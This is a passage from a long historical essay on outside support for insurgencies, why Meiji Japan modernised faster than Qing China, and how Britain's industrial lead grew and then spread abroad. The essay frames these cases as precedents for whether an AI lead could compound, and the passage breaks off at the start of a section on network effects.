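The guerrillas made their greatest contribution in early 1968, when they attacked towns across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. They suffered enormous losses and never fully recovered. But many Americans had believed the war was nearly won, and public support fell. President Lyndon Johnson refused his generals most of the extra troops they wanted and did not run again. American troop numbers dropped from more than 530,000 in 1968 to about 35,000 in 1972.

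By 1972 North Vietnam was fighting a largely conventional war. It lost perhaps 100,000 soldiers in a failed offensive that year, and China helped replace the lost equipment. The United States halved its aid to South Vietnam between 1973 and 1974. By late 1974 a fifth of the South Vietnamese air force could not fly for lack of fuel and parts, and each artillery piece could fire only three rounds a day. North Vietnamese tanks entered Saigon in April 1975.

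The guerrillas therefore helped persuade the Americans to leave, but a regular army with Soviet and Chinese weapons conquered the South. RAND thinks that without its sponsors, North Vietnam could at best have kept up a low-level insurgency. Even an insurgency like that might eventually have exhausted the Americans. Record himself says that France defeated the Algerian rebels mainly by cutting off their outside aid, but France still gave Algeria independence in 1962.

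Schu sees Vietnam as a problem for Arreguín-Toft's theory too. The book concedes that the United States was winning the military contest by 1969, partly through a programme to capture or kill the guerrillas' leaders. The communists won because they were willing to keep fighting longer, which is closer to Mack's explanation.

### Afghanistan and the Stinger missile

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to rescue a communist government. Its army bombed villages and drove millions of people into Pakistan and Iran. Arreguín-Toft's theory predicts that such methods will defeat guerrillas, but he accepts this war as a counterexample. Unlike the Boers, the mujahideen guerrillas had a safe country next door. Pakistan gave them bases and distributed weapons paid for mostly by the United States and Saudi Arabia. By 1987 American aid exceeded $600 million a year.

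Soviet helicopters were among the most dangerous weapons the Afghan guerrillas faced. In September 1986 the guerrillas began using the American Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile that homed in on an aircraft's heat. The first attack brought down three helicopters near Jalalabad. The American army later estimated that the guerrillas had shot down about 270 aircraft with 340 shots, but the estimate relied heavily on their own reports.

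Some former American officials believe the Stinger turned the war. The political scientist Alan Kuperman disagrees, because Soviet leaders had decided to leave before it could have had much effect. Mikhail Gorbachev had called the war a "bleeding wound" in February 1986, and in November, less than two months after the first Stinger attack, he told his colleagues they should end it within a year or two. Soviet crews also countered the missiles by dropping decoy flares, shielding their engines' exhaust, flying more often at night and staying higher.

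Kuperman's dates are strong evidence against the claim that Stingers caused the decision to withdraw. The missiles may still have helped the guerrillas, since aircraft that fly higher to avoid them give troops less accurate support. They probably made the last two years of the war more expensive for a government that already wanted to get out. The guerrillas had survived for almost seven years before the Stingers arrived, though they relied on Pakistan to do so.

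The Soviet army left in February 1989. The Afghan government surprised most observers by lasting another three years with Soviet money, food and weapons. It fell in April 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union collapsed and the aid stopped.

### The Taliban's return

American aircraft and Afghan allies drove the Taliban from Afghanistan's cities in late 2001. The Taliban's leaders regrouped in Pakistan and began a guerrilla war, mostly with rifles, machine guns and homemade bombs. The United States had satellites, drones and night-vision equipment, and its troop numbers in Afghanistan peaked at about 100,000 in 2011. It killed thousands of Taliban fighters but could not stop others from replacing them.

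The Taliban received much less advanced equipment from outside than North Vietnam or the mujahideen had. Pakistan denied supporting them, although American officials repeatedly accused its intelligence service of doing so. The most valuable help the Taliban received was probably refuge in Pakistan. American drones often struck Pakistan's border areas but rarely the cities where senior Taliban leaders lived. The United States was reluctant to break with Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and controlled the main supply routes to American forces in Afghanistan.

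In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw from Afghanistan in return for Taliban promises about terrorism and peace talks. The Afghan government, which took no part in the agreement, had an air force and, on paper, a larger army than the Taliban. But it depended on the United States for soldiers' pay and air support, and on foreign contractors to keep its aircraft flying. When the Americans and the contractors left in 2021, its army collapsed, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

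This fits a less noticed finding in RAND's study that governments also become dependent on their sponsors and often lose when support ends early. The Taliban had less outside help than the Afghan government, but they did not lose it when the Americans withdrew.

### Myanmar since 2021

In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government and shot protesters. Opponents formed hundreds of armed groups, and many trained with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. No foreign government openly armed them. They made some of their own weapons, bought or captured others, and raised money from Myanmar people abroad.

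The army had jets and helicopters, but the resistance was quicker to use small drones. From about 2022 its fighters adapted cheap commercial models, including some made for spraying crops, to drop explosives on army posts. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies began a large offensive near the Chinese border, using drones to bomb army positions before attacking on the ground. In August 2024 the alliance took Lashio, where the army lost a regional command headquarters for the first time.

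The Myanmar rebels' lead in drones lasted only a few years. Anyone could buy the same Chinese models, and the army had more money. It bought drones in large numbers, set up specialised drone units and jammed the rebels' signals. It also began conscription in 2024 to replace its losses. In 2025 it retook several towns on the road from Mandalay to China.

China changed its policy over the same period. It appears to have tolerated the 2023 offensive, partly because it wanted to shut down fraud centres along the border. As the rebels advanced, it began to fear that the Myanmar state would collapse. China closed border crossings, cut off electricity to rebel areas and pressed the ethnic armies to stop. One of them handed Lashio back in April 2025, and another agreed in October to give up two more towns.

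The army's drones and China's pressure combined to weaken the rebels, so it is hard to tell which did more harm. In Lashio, the pressure seems to have mattered at least as much, since the army had failed to retake the city by force. In the western state of Rakhine, where China had less control over supplies, the Arakan Army still held most of the territory at the beginning of 2026.

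## Why Meiji Japan caught up and Qing China did not

In the second half of the nineteenth century, China and Japan, both still governing themselves, tried to match the Western powers' technology. Neither could pay for the shipyards, schools and modern armies this required without changing how it raised and spent money. They went to war with each other in 1894, and Japan won decisively.

### Two shocks

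Britain went to war with China in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. China lost this First Opium War, and in 1842 gave up Hong Kong and opened Shanghai and four other ports to foreign trade. In the Second Opium War, from 1856 to 1860, British and French troops reached Beijing. In 1858 China ceded 600,000 square kilometres to Russia to avoid fighting on two fronts, according to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018). Under what the Chinese came to call the unequal treaties, foreigners in China answered only to their own countries' courts, and China could not set its own tariffs.

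Japan suffered much less than China. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into the bay at Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun, Japan's military ruler, gave way and by 1858 had signed treaties like China's. His officials had already heard about the Opium Wars and expected Japan to be next. In 1863 and 1864 Western ships bombarded Satsuma and Choshu, two of Japan's roughly 260 domains. Leaders from these domains had seen what the ships could do, and in 1868 they helped overthrow the shogun and set up a new government under the Meiji emperor.

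### Arsenals in China and a new state in Japan

China's response, the Self-Strengthening Movement, began in 1861. Provincial officials led it because the court had let them raise armies and taxes to fight the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war from 1850 to 1864. They built the Jiangnan Arsenal near Shanghai and a navy yard at Fuzhou. They also opened mines, telegraph lines and a steamship company.

Elman (2004) argues in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China’s Self-Strengthening Reforms* that historians long treated these projects as failures largely because of hindsight. In 1872 the Jiangnan Arsenal built a warship with 26 guns and 1,800 horsepower. Some fifteen years later, Yokosuka, Japan's leading yard, finished its largest wooden warships, which had 12 guns and 1,622 horsepower. The Fuzhou yard spent 5.4 million taels (a tael was a little over an ounce of silver) from 1866 to 1874,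 about twice what Yokosuka had spent in its first four years.

The Jiangnan Arsenal's rifles cost more than imported ones and were worse. The Fuzhou shipyard launched fifteen ships in the five years to 1874 but only nineteen more by 1897, as money ran short and officials lost interest. Most of its ships were wooden, while European navies were already changing to iron and steel.

The Meiji government's reforms went far beyond weapons.

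| | China, 1861–94 | Japan, 1868–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | Provinces kept their own armies and much of their revenue | The government replaced the domains with prefectures from 1871 |
| Main new taxes | Customs duties and a tax on goods in transit | A land tax of 3% of assessed value, from 1873 |
| Armed forces | Regional armies and four fleets | Conscription from 1873, with one army and one navy |
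| Schools | A few language and technical schools | Compulsory elementary schooling from 1872 |
| Study abroad | 67 naval students sent to Europe, 1877–86 | About 100 officials and students on the Iwakura mission of 1871–73, and many others later |

The Japanese government also hired about 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who stayed four years on average. Their pay made up about 2 per cent of government spending in 1876. One purchasing agent said that Japan needed a "live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, as well as the machinery itself.

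Many Japanese hated the reforms. Peasants revolted against the land tax, conscription and schools. Some believed the government was sending their blood to foreigners through the telegraph wires. Samurai, the hereditary warriors, rebelled over losing their stipends and swords. The government cut the land tax to 2.5 per cent in 1877, and that year its conscript army crushed the last and largest samurai revolt, in Satsuma. In China, the court more often gave way. Officials tore up the country's first working railway in 1877 amid local unrest, and the court did not allow railway building in earnest until 1889.

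### Technical books in Japanese

In 1870, a Japanese engineer who knew no foreign languages had almost no technical books to read. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. They found that 84 per cent of those published by 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while 71 books were in Arabic.

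Translators first had to agree on Japanese words for things such as steam engines. The shogun's government had set up an institute to compile an English–Japanese dictionary, which appeared in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The telegraph, for example, became *denshin*, "electric message". Japanese had been gaining about 100 new words a year, but after 1871 it gained more than 1,000 a year.

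Translators had translated only 8 Western technical books into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the translators they could identify from 1870 to 1885 worked for the government. A private publisher had little reason to pay for a translation that a competitor could paraphrase. By 1890 Japanese had more technical books, including original works, than any other language except English and French.

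To find out whether the books helped industry, the economists measured how much each industry could learn from British inventions. They took 460 English-language technical manuals and compared their vocabulary with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If *B* lists how often each term appears in the patents, giving less weight to terms that are common everywhere, and *M* does the same for an industry's manuals, the industry's score is

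*B* · *M* / (‖*B*‖ ‖*M*‖).

The score is 0 if the two have no terms in common and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while lead, zinc and spices scored about 0.01 or less. The economists then compared these scores with export growth from the early 1880s to the late 1900s, using trade records for 93 industries in 37 countries and colonies.

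In Japan, an industry whose score was one standard deviation higher than another's had export growth that was 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth that was 1.2 points faster. In the other places, taken together, high-scoring industries grew more slowly than the rest. The timing also fits, since Japan's high-scoring industries did worse than its others from 1875 to 1880. The relationship turned positive around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895, when the books had been accumulating for about a decade. Manufactured goods rose from about a quarter of Japan's exports in 1883 to around 60 per cent in 1896.

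This is good evidence that something in the 1880s helped Japanese industries use British technology, and that opening the country to trade in 1858 had not been enough. The evidence that the books were responsible is weaker. Graduates of the new engineering college, who had studied British manuals in English, began work at about the same time and would have helped many of the same industries. The scores also explain only 11 per cent of the variation in export growth among Japanese industries. In places that spoke one of the four main technical languages, high-scoring industries grew less than one percentage point faster than others, although the economists reasonably reply that Japan had more to learn.

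China also had translators. The Jiangnan Arsenal produced Chinese textbooks on manufacturing, but according to Elman, teachers at the arsenal's own language school avoided using them. The school's students also practised the formal essays required for the civil service examinations, which remained the surest route to a career. As late as 1950, there were only about 1,000 technical books in Chinese. The Communist government raised that number to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but incomes barely grew. Juhász and colleagues therefore consider such books necessary but not sufficient for industrial growth.

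### The war of 1894–95

Japan sent an expedition to Taiwan in 1874, which alarmed Chinese officials and set off a naval arms race, according to War on the Rocks. China seemed to be winning. Its northern Beiyang Fleet had two German-built battleships that no Japanese ship could match. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* mentions a claim, still popular in Chinese films, that this fleet was larger than the whole United States Navy. When the two countries went to war over Korea in the summer of 1894, most observers expected China to win.

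The main fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September.

| | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Ships in the main action | 10, with a few more arriving later | 12 |
| Largest ships | Two battleships of over 7,000 tons | Cruisers of about 4,200 tons |
| Guns of 12 inches or more | 8 | 3 |
| Medium quick-firing guns | Almost none | More than 60 |
| Top speed of the fastest ship | About 18 knots | About 23 knots |

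The Chinese ships advanced side by side at about seven knots, so that the battleships could fire their heaviest guns forward. Japan's four fastest cruisers crossed in front of them at twice that speed and attacked the small, old ships at one end of the line. Early in the battle, the bridge of the Chinese flagship collapsed, injuring Admiral Ding Ruchang. The flagship soon lost its means of signalling, so Ding's captains had to fight without orders. China lost five ships that day and Japan lost none.

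Japanese shells hit each Chinese battleship more than 150 times without breaking through its main armour, but they started fires, killed men on deck and sank weaker ships. The battleships' guns took minutes to reload and had very few explosive shells. One of those shells hit the Japanese flagship, *Matsushima*, setting off ammunition on board and killing or wounding about a hundred men. The China Project's *China's 'southern disaster'* (2023) blames corruption and infighting for shells that contained sand instead of explosive. With better ammunition, China might have done much more damage.

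The Chinese fleet was also out of date, although its battleships had arrived from Germany only in 1885. China had bought no large warships since 1888, partly because the court spent naval funds on a palace for the Empress Dowager Cixi, who dominated the government. Quick-firing guns spread in those years, and Japan bought them and new cruisers without needing to design either itself. Its fastest cruiser, *Yoshino*, came from the Armstrong yard in Britain, which had also built two of the Chinese cruisers at the Yalu.

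China's other three fleets mostly left the Beiyang fleet to fight Japan alone. In 1884, when a French squadron destroyed the Fuzhou fleet in its harbour, the rest of China's fleets had also mostly stayed out of the fighting. After the Beiyang fleet surrendered in February 1895, a Chinese official asked Japan to return one of the ships because it belonged to Guangdong province, which had taken no part in the fighting.

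On land, equipment seems to have mattered even less. Elman cites the historian Allen Fung, who found that Chinese troops were well armed early in the war but were less well trained than the Japanese, who outnumbered them in the major battles. China had about ten times as many people as Japan but could not get enough soldiers to the right place. Once the Japanese army threatened Beijing, the court made peace. It gave up Taiwan and agreed to pay 200 million taels, more than two and a half times its tax revenue for 1884.

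### Ending the unequal treaties

A main reason the Meiji government adopted Western-style courts and police was to persuade foreign governments to revise the treaties. Britain agreed on 16 July 1894, about two weeks before Japan declared war on China, so Japan's victory in that war can't have been the cause. The new treaty and similar ones with other powers took effect in 1899 and put foreigners in Japan under Japanese law. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, 53 years after signing it away.

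China began a similar reform of its laws in 1902, using Japan as a model. It did not recover control of its tariffs until around 1930, and Britain and the United States kept their legal privileges there until 1943.

### Why the results differed

Juhász and colleagues estimate that Japan had eight times as much tax revenue per head as China in 1884. Japan spent 11 per cent of its budget on education in 1880, so at that ratio China would have needed about 88 per cent of its revenue to spend as much per head. Part of this advantage predated the Meiji reforms. *Asia's Little Divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014) compares the two states before 1850. In a summary, *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, Pseudoerasmus (2014) notes that Chinese taxes per head had fallen even as the economy grew. Japan's rulers were already paying for more roads, ports and emergency granaries.

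China's low revenue per person explains its lack of schools better than it explains its defeat at sea. Because its population was so large, its total revenue was about as high as Japan's, which should have been enough to keep one fleet up to date. Beijing's problem was controlling the money. When it began to reform provincial finances in the 1900s, reported revenue rose from 105 million taels in 1903 to 235 million in 1908, mostly because provinces declared income they had been hiding.

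The provinces had gained much of this independence during the Taiping Rebellion. The rebellion killed at least 20 million people, while Japan's civil war of 1868–69 killed fewer than 10,000 and left the winners in charge of the whole country. But the rebellion also brought to power the officials who built China's arsenals. It helps explain why China had four fleets, but it ended thirty years before the war with Japan, so it explains less well why Beijing never merged them.

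Koyama and colleagues argue that China's size explains the difference. In their model, a government's military strength weakens with distance from its base, and its military costs rise with the square of its strength at the base. Suppose that any government costs 100 to run, that a foreign threat requires a strength of 10 at the frontier, and that strength falls by 1 for each unit of distance. A single government facing threats at both ends of a country puts its base in the middle, so it needs a strength of 10 plus half the country's length. Two governments can each put their base at one frontier, where a strength of 10 is enough.

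| Threat | Cost with one government | Cost with two |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier, country of any length | 200 | 300 |
| Both frontiers, country 4 units long | 244 | 400 |
| Both frontiers, country 20 units long | 500 | 400 |

For centuries China's main enemies had come from the northern steppe, and the cheapest way to defend against them was with a single government near that frontier. When Western navies appeared in the south and east, while Russia pressed from the north, it became cheaper to let the coastal provinces defend themselves. In Japan, the same threat made it wasteful to divide defence among many small domains. Reform also requires officials throughout the country, and China had few in the interior.

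The model explains why the same threat led Japan to centralize and China to decentralize. But Korea and Vietnam were smaller than China and still lost their independence. Koyama and colleagues explain this by arguing that the weakest states collapse and mid-sized ones have the most reason to reform, though it is much easier to tell which states are which once their fates are known. They also acknowledge that the model doesn't predict whether reforms will succeed.

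Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, attribute the difference to what each country's elite believed. They think geography should have made China the more eager to reform, since its long land borders gave it more to fear. But China had dominated Asia for centuries, so its elite trusted the old institutions, while Japan's leaders were used to being weak. Many Chinese officials in the 1860s believed that China could beat the Europeans if it really tried. As late as 1898, Cixi and her allies stopped a programme of major reforms after about a hundred days.

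Court politics delayed change in China, but the theory that entrenched beliefs slowed reform is hard to test on two countries, because the main evidence that the beliefs were entrenched is the slow reform itself. Chinese leaders also disagreed among themselves. A review of Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* points out that officials such as Li Hongzhang, who built the Beiyang fleet, wanted economic development as much as the Japanese did. Li lacked a national treasury and the power to overrule his opponents. The court also had good reason to fear change, since the provincial assemblies it finally created helped overthrow the dynasty in 1911–12.

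Luck also helped Japan. Perry arrived eleven years after China's first defeat, which gave the Japanese a warning that the Chinese never had. The Battle of the Yalu might have gone differently if the Chinese had carried more explosive shells, and historians might then have praised China's arsenals. Education About Asia notes that both countries rewrote their histories after 1895 to fit the result. But luck in one battle can't explain why China also lost on land, or why Japan's exports changed so quickly.

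Central control of money and soldiers seems to have mattered most. It let Japan pay for schools and translators and keep its forces together. The lack of it hurt China even where its ships and guns were good. Taxes, civil war and size all affected how much control each government could have, and court politics affected whether it tried to get more. The translated books probably mattered more for industry than for the war with China, since their effect on exports was only becoming clear in 1895 and Japan had bought its best ships abroad.

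### Advantages that colonised peoples lacked

Both countries had decades to respond. China had 52 years between its first defeat by Britain and its war with Japan in 1894, and Japan had 41 years between Perry's arrival and that war. The Aztec and Inca states lasted only a year or two after the Spaniards reached them. Western governments mostly wanted trade from China and Japan, and could get it without the expense of ruling them.

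China and Japan could also buy from rival suppliers. Britain had dropped its last controls on machinery exports in 1843, and its firms competed with French, German and American ones. The Fuzhou shipyard relied on French engineers and the Jiangnan arsenal on British and American ones, and Li Hongzhang increasingly bought guns from Krupp in Germany. Japan modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's, then on Germany's. Some Chinese officials suspected the French of selling them obsolete designs, but China could at least buy from another country instead.

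A colony usually had no such choice. Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and in 1950 there were fewer than 100 technical books in Korean, compared with about 70,000 in Japanese. Under Japanese rule, some Koreans could read the Japanese books, but they had no government of their own to translate technical books, hire foreign engineers or build a national army. British India had modern cotton mills before Japan did, but in 1882 its British rulers abolished the duties on imported cotton cloth, which competed with cloth from those mills. Japan could not set its own tariffs then either, but its government could decide how to spend its tax revenue.

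## How Britain's industrial lead grew and then spread abroad

In 1750 China and India together made more than half of the world's manufactured goods, while Britain made about 2 per cent. By 1880 Britain made about 23 per cent, more than any other country. Its lead reinforced itself for roughly a century, which is why the researcher Tom Davidson has used it as a precedent for AI. But the improvements that widened the lead also made British methods worth copying, and by 1913 both the United States and Germany manufactured more than Britain did.

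### Coal, steam and machine tools

*The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen 2010) argues that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap. A labour-saving machine could therefore be profitable in Britain but lose money elsewhere. With a spinning jenny, for example, a woman could spin in a couple of hours what took her all day on a wheel, but the jenny cost far more. Britain had over 20,000 jennies in 1787, while France had 900 in 1790, most of them in large factories with state support.

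Cheap coal also let British firms pay high wages and still compete. When a British company began making plate glass with French methods, the director of the French works at Saint-Gobain thought it was bound to fail because "an Englishman spends three times more than a Frenchman" on food and drink. But coal cut the British company's fuel costs to a sixth of the French level.

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. In 1727 such an engine burned 44 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. Coal mines could run these engines because they had waste coal that nobody would buy. The pumps let miners dig deeper, which kept coal cheap and made more engines worth building. Engineers learned from the engines already running, and by 1847 the best ones needed only 3 pounds for the same work, an average improvement of about 2.2 per cent a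 year.

Better tools also led to further improvements. James Watt's more efficient engine needed a cylinder that fitted its piston closely, and in the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore one. Wilkinson then used one of Watt's first engines to blow air into his own furnaces. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay made a lathe that cut accurate metal screws. A screw guides the cutting tool on this kind of lathe, so a more accurate screw made a better lathe, which could cut a still more accurate screw. Several of Maudslay's workers later opened machine works in or near Manchester.

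Lancashire, the county around Manchester, already had many of the craftsmen who made parts for Britain's watches. They knew how to cut small, precise gears, and spinning machines needed gears. Broadberry, Fremdling and Solar (2008) explain in *European Industry, 1700* why cotton mills then gathered in the same towns. Mills gained little by growing larger but benefited from having others nearby, because they could copy one another, hire from the same workforce and share suppliers. A foreigner who bought one mill's machines did not get these advantages of location.

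The historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute Allen's account of the jenny, arguing that high wages cannot explain its invention because women who spun by hand earned too little. Allen's argument is stronger for steam, since no other European country had as many mines to drain or as much waste coal to burn.

### How large the lead was

The usual figures for shares of world manufacturing come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives the same percentages up to 1900.

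| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 14.8 |

These numbers are less precise than they look. Another series, reproduced by Fordham University, gives Britain 31.8 per cent in 1870 and the United States 23.3. The two series may differ so much because of how they treat Asian handicrafts, which left few records. The series are much closer for 1913, where the second gives Britain 14 per cent and the United States 35.8.

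Britain's share of total world output, which includes farming and services, was much smaller, at about 9 per cent in 1870 according to the economist Angus Maddison. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) cites his estimate that India's total output in 1820 was about three times Britain's.

A country's share can also rise because others decline. India's share of world industry fell from about 25 per cent in 1750 to 2 per cent in 1900, and British factories were only part of the cause. Clingingsmith and Williamson argue that the collapse of the Mughal empire had already hurt Indian farming, which raised grain prices and therefore weavers' wages. Indian cloth made up 38 per cent of the textile trade with West Africa in the 1730s but only 22 per cent in the 1780s, before most British factories existed.

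Bairoch also estimated manufacturing per head, with Britain's level in 1900 set at 100. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* prints his figures and calls the data "far from perfect". Britain led Germany by 16 points in 1830, 62 in 1880 and 30 in 1913, so the gap grew for at least fifty years before it began to close.

The American figures show that a long time lag can give the leader little protection. In 1900 the United States stood at 69, a level Britain had reached in about 1864 if its growth between Bairoch's dates was steady, so the backward-looking lag was 36 years. But the United States climbed to 126 by 1913 and, on the same assumption, passed Britain's 1900 level in about 1907. The forward-looking lag was only seven years because American industry gained points about five times as fast as British industry had when it rose from 69 to its 1900 level.

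### Keeping workers and machines at home

Britain tried for more than a century to stop its technology from leaving. In 1719 Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and penalized anyone who enticed them. It was then mainly worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers, according to an extract from Gavin Weightman's history on Grove Atlantic's website. After 1750 foreign agents turned to textiles. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, an exile from near Manchester, who spent decades collecting samples of British tools for the French government and persuading skilled workers to move to France. Parliament responded with more laws, which also banned the export of important tools and machines.

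The laws could not stop people from carrying knowledge abroad in their heads. Samuel Slater had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed to New York without drawings or models and without telling the authorities his trade. By the end of 1790 he had built working copies of the machines from memory in Pawtucket, Rhode Island.

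William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building wool-spinning machines in 1799 at Verviers, in what is now Belgium. His son John opened an engineering works near Liège in 1817 that made steam engines and later locomotives for customers across Europe. By 1860, according to Bairoch's figures, Belgium manufactured more per head than any country except Britain.

Jeremy (1977) concludes in *Damming the Flood* that the bans became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. His evidence is the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the bans. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept its controls on machinery, so a mechanic could legally build a machine abroad that he could not legally export. From 1825 the board licensed exports of many machines, but not spinning machines. A foreign firm could then buy British machine tools and use them to make spinning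 machines itself.

British machine makers wanted the remaining export bans repealed because they were losing sales to smugglers and to foreign firms such as Cockerill's. They argued that foreigners would get the machines anyway, and that a bigger market would let British workshops expand and improve. Many cotton manufacturers opposed repeal, including some who supported free trade in everything else, because the machines would go to their competitors. Parliament repealed the bans in 1843.

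The bans probably made copying slower and more expensive, but much of the delay would have happened without them. The French knew about the jenny, and their government even subsidised it, but few French spinners had reason to buy one while wages were low. Many continental businessmen also had good reason to keep improving older methods, such as smelting iron with charcoal, until British methods became cheaper even at continental prices. Broadberry and colleagues reject the old view that these businessmen were simply unenterprising.

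Allen calls this the tipping point. Suppose coal cost six times as much in a French town as at a British mine, the same ratio as in the glass industry. An 1847 engine burning 3 pounds an hour in that town would cost as much to fuel as one burning 18 pounds an hour at the mine. In 1727, an engine at a mine had needed more than twice that amount. British engineers had made coal prices almost irrelevant, and so had almost eliminated the advantage Britain gained from cheap coal, one of its main ones. Followers could also skip the early machines and start with the best ones. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on whether an AI lead could compound, likewise holds that Britain's lead spread because conditions favoured convergence, despite efforts to prevent it.

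### Steel, dyes and electricity

Britain lost its lead in several industries that its inventors had helped to start. Henry Bessemer announced a cheap way of making steel in 1856, and in the late 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and his cousin Percy Gilchrist worked out how to make it from ores containing phosphorus. Germany benefited most from their method, because it had taken large deposits of such ore from France in 1871. By 1913 the United States made about 32 million tonnes of steel a year, Germany 18 million and Britain 8 million.

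William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856. German companies hired university chemists and gave them laboratories to search systematically for new dyes. By 1913 these companies made more than four-fifths of the world's supply. The largest electrical equipment firms were American and German. London alone had dozens of electricity suppliers, which used ten different frequencies, so an appliance made for one district might not work in the next.

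Starting early could itself be a disadvantage. A British manufacturer with a working steam engine would replace it only if electricity saved enough to cover the whole cost of new equipment. Someone building a new factory in Chicago or Berlin had to buy equipment anyway, and would choose electricity if it was even slightly cheaper overall.

Followers could also protect their new industries with tariffs. According to Clingingsmith and Williamson, American tariffs averaged about 30 per cent in 1885, while India's, which British officials set, averaged 3 per cent. Grübler's *Industrialization as a Historical Phenomenon* (1995) places England alone at the centre of the textile age, but alongside Germany, the United States, France and the Low Countries in the age of heavy engineering, from about 1850 to 1940.

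### Ding's argument about diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gets ahead more by using general-purpose technologies widely than by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. Many accounts of this period assume the latter. General-purpose technologies keep improving and have uses in many industries, but they do little for the economy as a whole until factories, farms and railways have adapted them to their own needs, which takes decades. Ding expects the country with the most ordinary engineers and mechanics to do this fastest, even if another country has better scientists.

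France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools in the early nineteenth century, but Britain had more people who could build and repair iron machinery. Later, Germany dominated the dye industry, while the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through industries from sewing machines to bicycles and cars. By Maddison's estimates, American output per head was slightly higher than Britain's in 1913. Germany's was only about three-quarters of Britain's, which suggests that dominating new industries was not enough to overtake Britain in productivity.

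This comparison supports Ding, but the United States also had more land, more minerals and a much larger domestic market than either rival, and those advantages would have raised its productivity anyway. Ding also limited his claim in an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European research institute for trade policy, saying that he was asking how technology made Britain the leader in productivity, not offering a complete explanation of why it became a great power.

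Productivity is an incomplete guide to whether one country can check another. Germany was less productive than Britain in 1914, but a large coalition needed more than four years to defeat it. Ding considers the German chemical industry's direct effect on the wider economy modest, but the industry supplied the chlorine gas used at Ypres and the synthetic nitrates that let Germany keep making munitions after the British navy cut off imports from Chile.

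### Naval power, empire and other great powers

Britain already had the world's strongest navy in 1805, when it beat France and Spain at Trafalgar with wooden sailing ships. Industry helped it keep that lead. In 1859 France launched *Gloire*, the first ocean-going warship with iron armour. Britain launched the larger, iron-hulled *Warrior* a year later and, because it had more ironworks and shipyards, went on to build more such ships than France could.

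British forces also used steamships, railways and the telegraph to conquer and hold distant territory, and steam gunboats helped them win the Opium Wars. By 1913 the empire contained nearly a quarter of the world's people. Britain had taken control of much of India by 1818, before steam power had much military use, so not all of the empire resulted from industrialisation.

Britain had much less success imposing its will on other great powers. Even in 1880, when its share of manufacturing was highest in Bairoch's table, Britain made 23 per cent of the world's manufactured goods and the rest of Europe made 38 per cent. Britain also kept a small army, and its navy could not reach far inland. In the Crimean War of 1853–56 it relied on France for most of the allied troops. The two countries made Russia give up its Black Sea fleet, but Russia renounced that promise in 1870, while France was losing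 its war with Prussia. In 1864 the British government hinted that it would defend Denmark against Prussia and Austria, but it found no ally willing to supply an army and did not intervene.

As its rivals industrialised, Britain had to choose which of them to oppose. From 1889 it aimed to have as many battleships as the next two navies combined. By the early 1900s it could no longer afford to match every rival, so it allied with Japan, settled its colonial disputes with France and accepted American dominance in the Caribbean. This let it bring ships home to face Germany.

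In 1906 Britain launched *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and well armed that it made earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany launched its first ship of this type two years later. Britain stayed ahead by building more of them, and the German fleet spent most of the First World War in port. But the British navy could not stop the German army from invading Belgium and France.

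## Network effects and the durability of platform monopolies

Britain lost its industrial lead once foreign factories could make the same goods as cheaply. But a firm that perfectly copies a leading social network or operating system may still attract no users, because people value such products partly because others use them. Economists call this a network effect, and it also occurs outside software. *Path Dependence*, an article in an online encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use it.

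Users can also improve a product by supplying data. A search engine records which results people click on and uses those records to rank results for similar searches. A popular engine therefore improves faster, and its better results attract more users. Some models of AI competition include a similar feedback, in which developers learn from their users. A follower may fully understand the technology and still lack the users or the data.

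### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

In a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur described how a small early lead can decide this kind of contest. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he wrote it, he needed six years and 14 rewrites to get it published.

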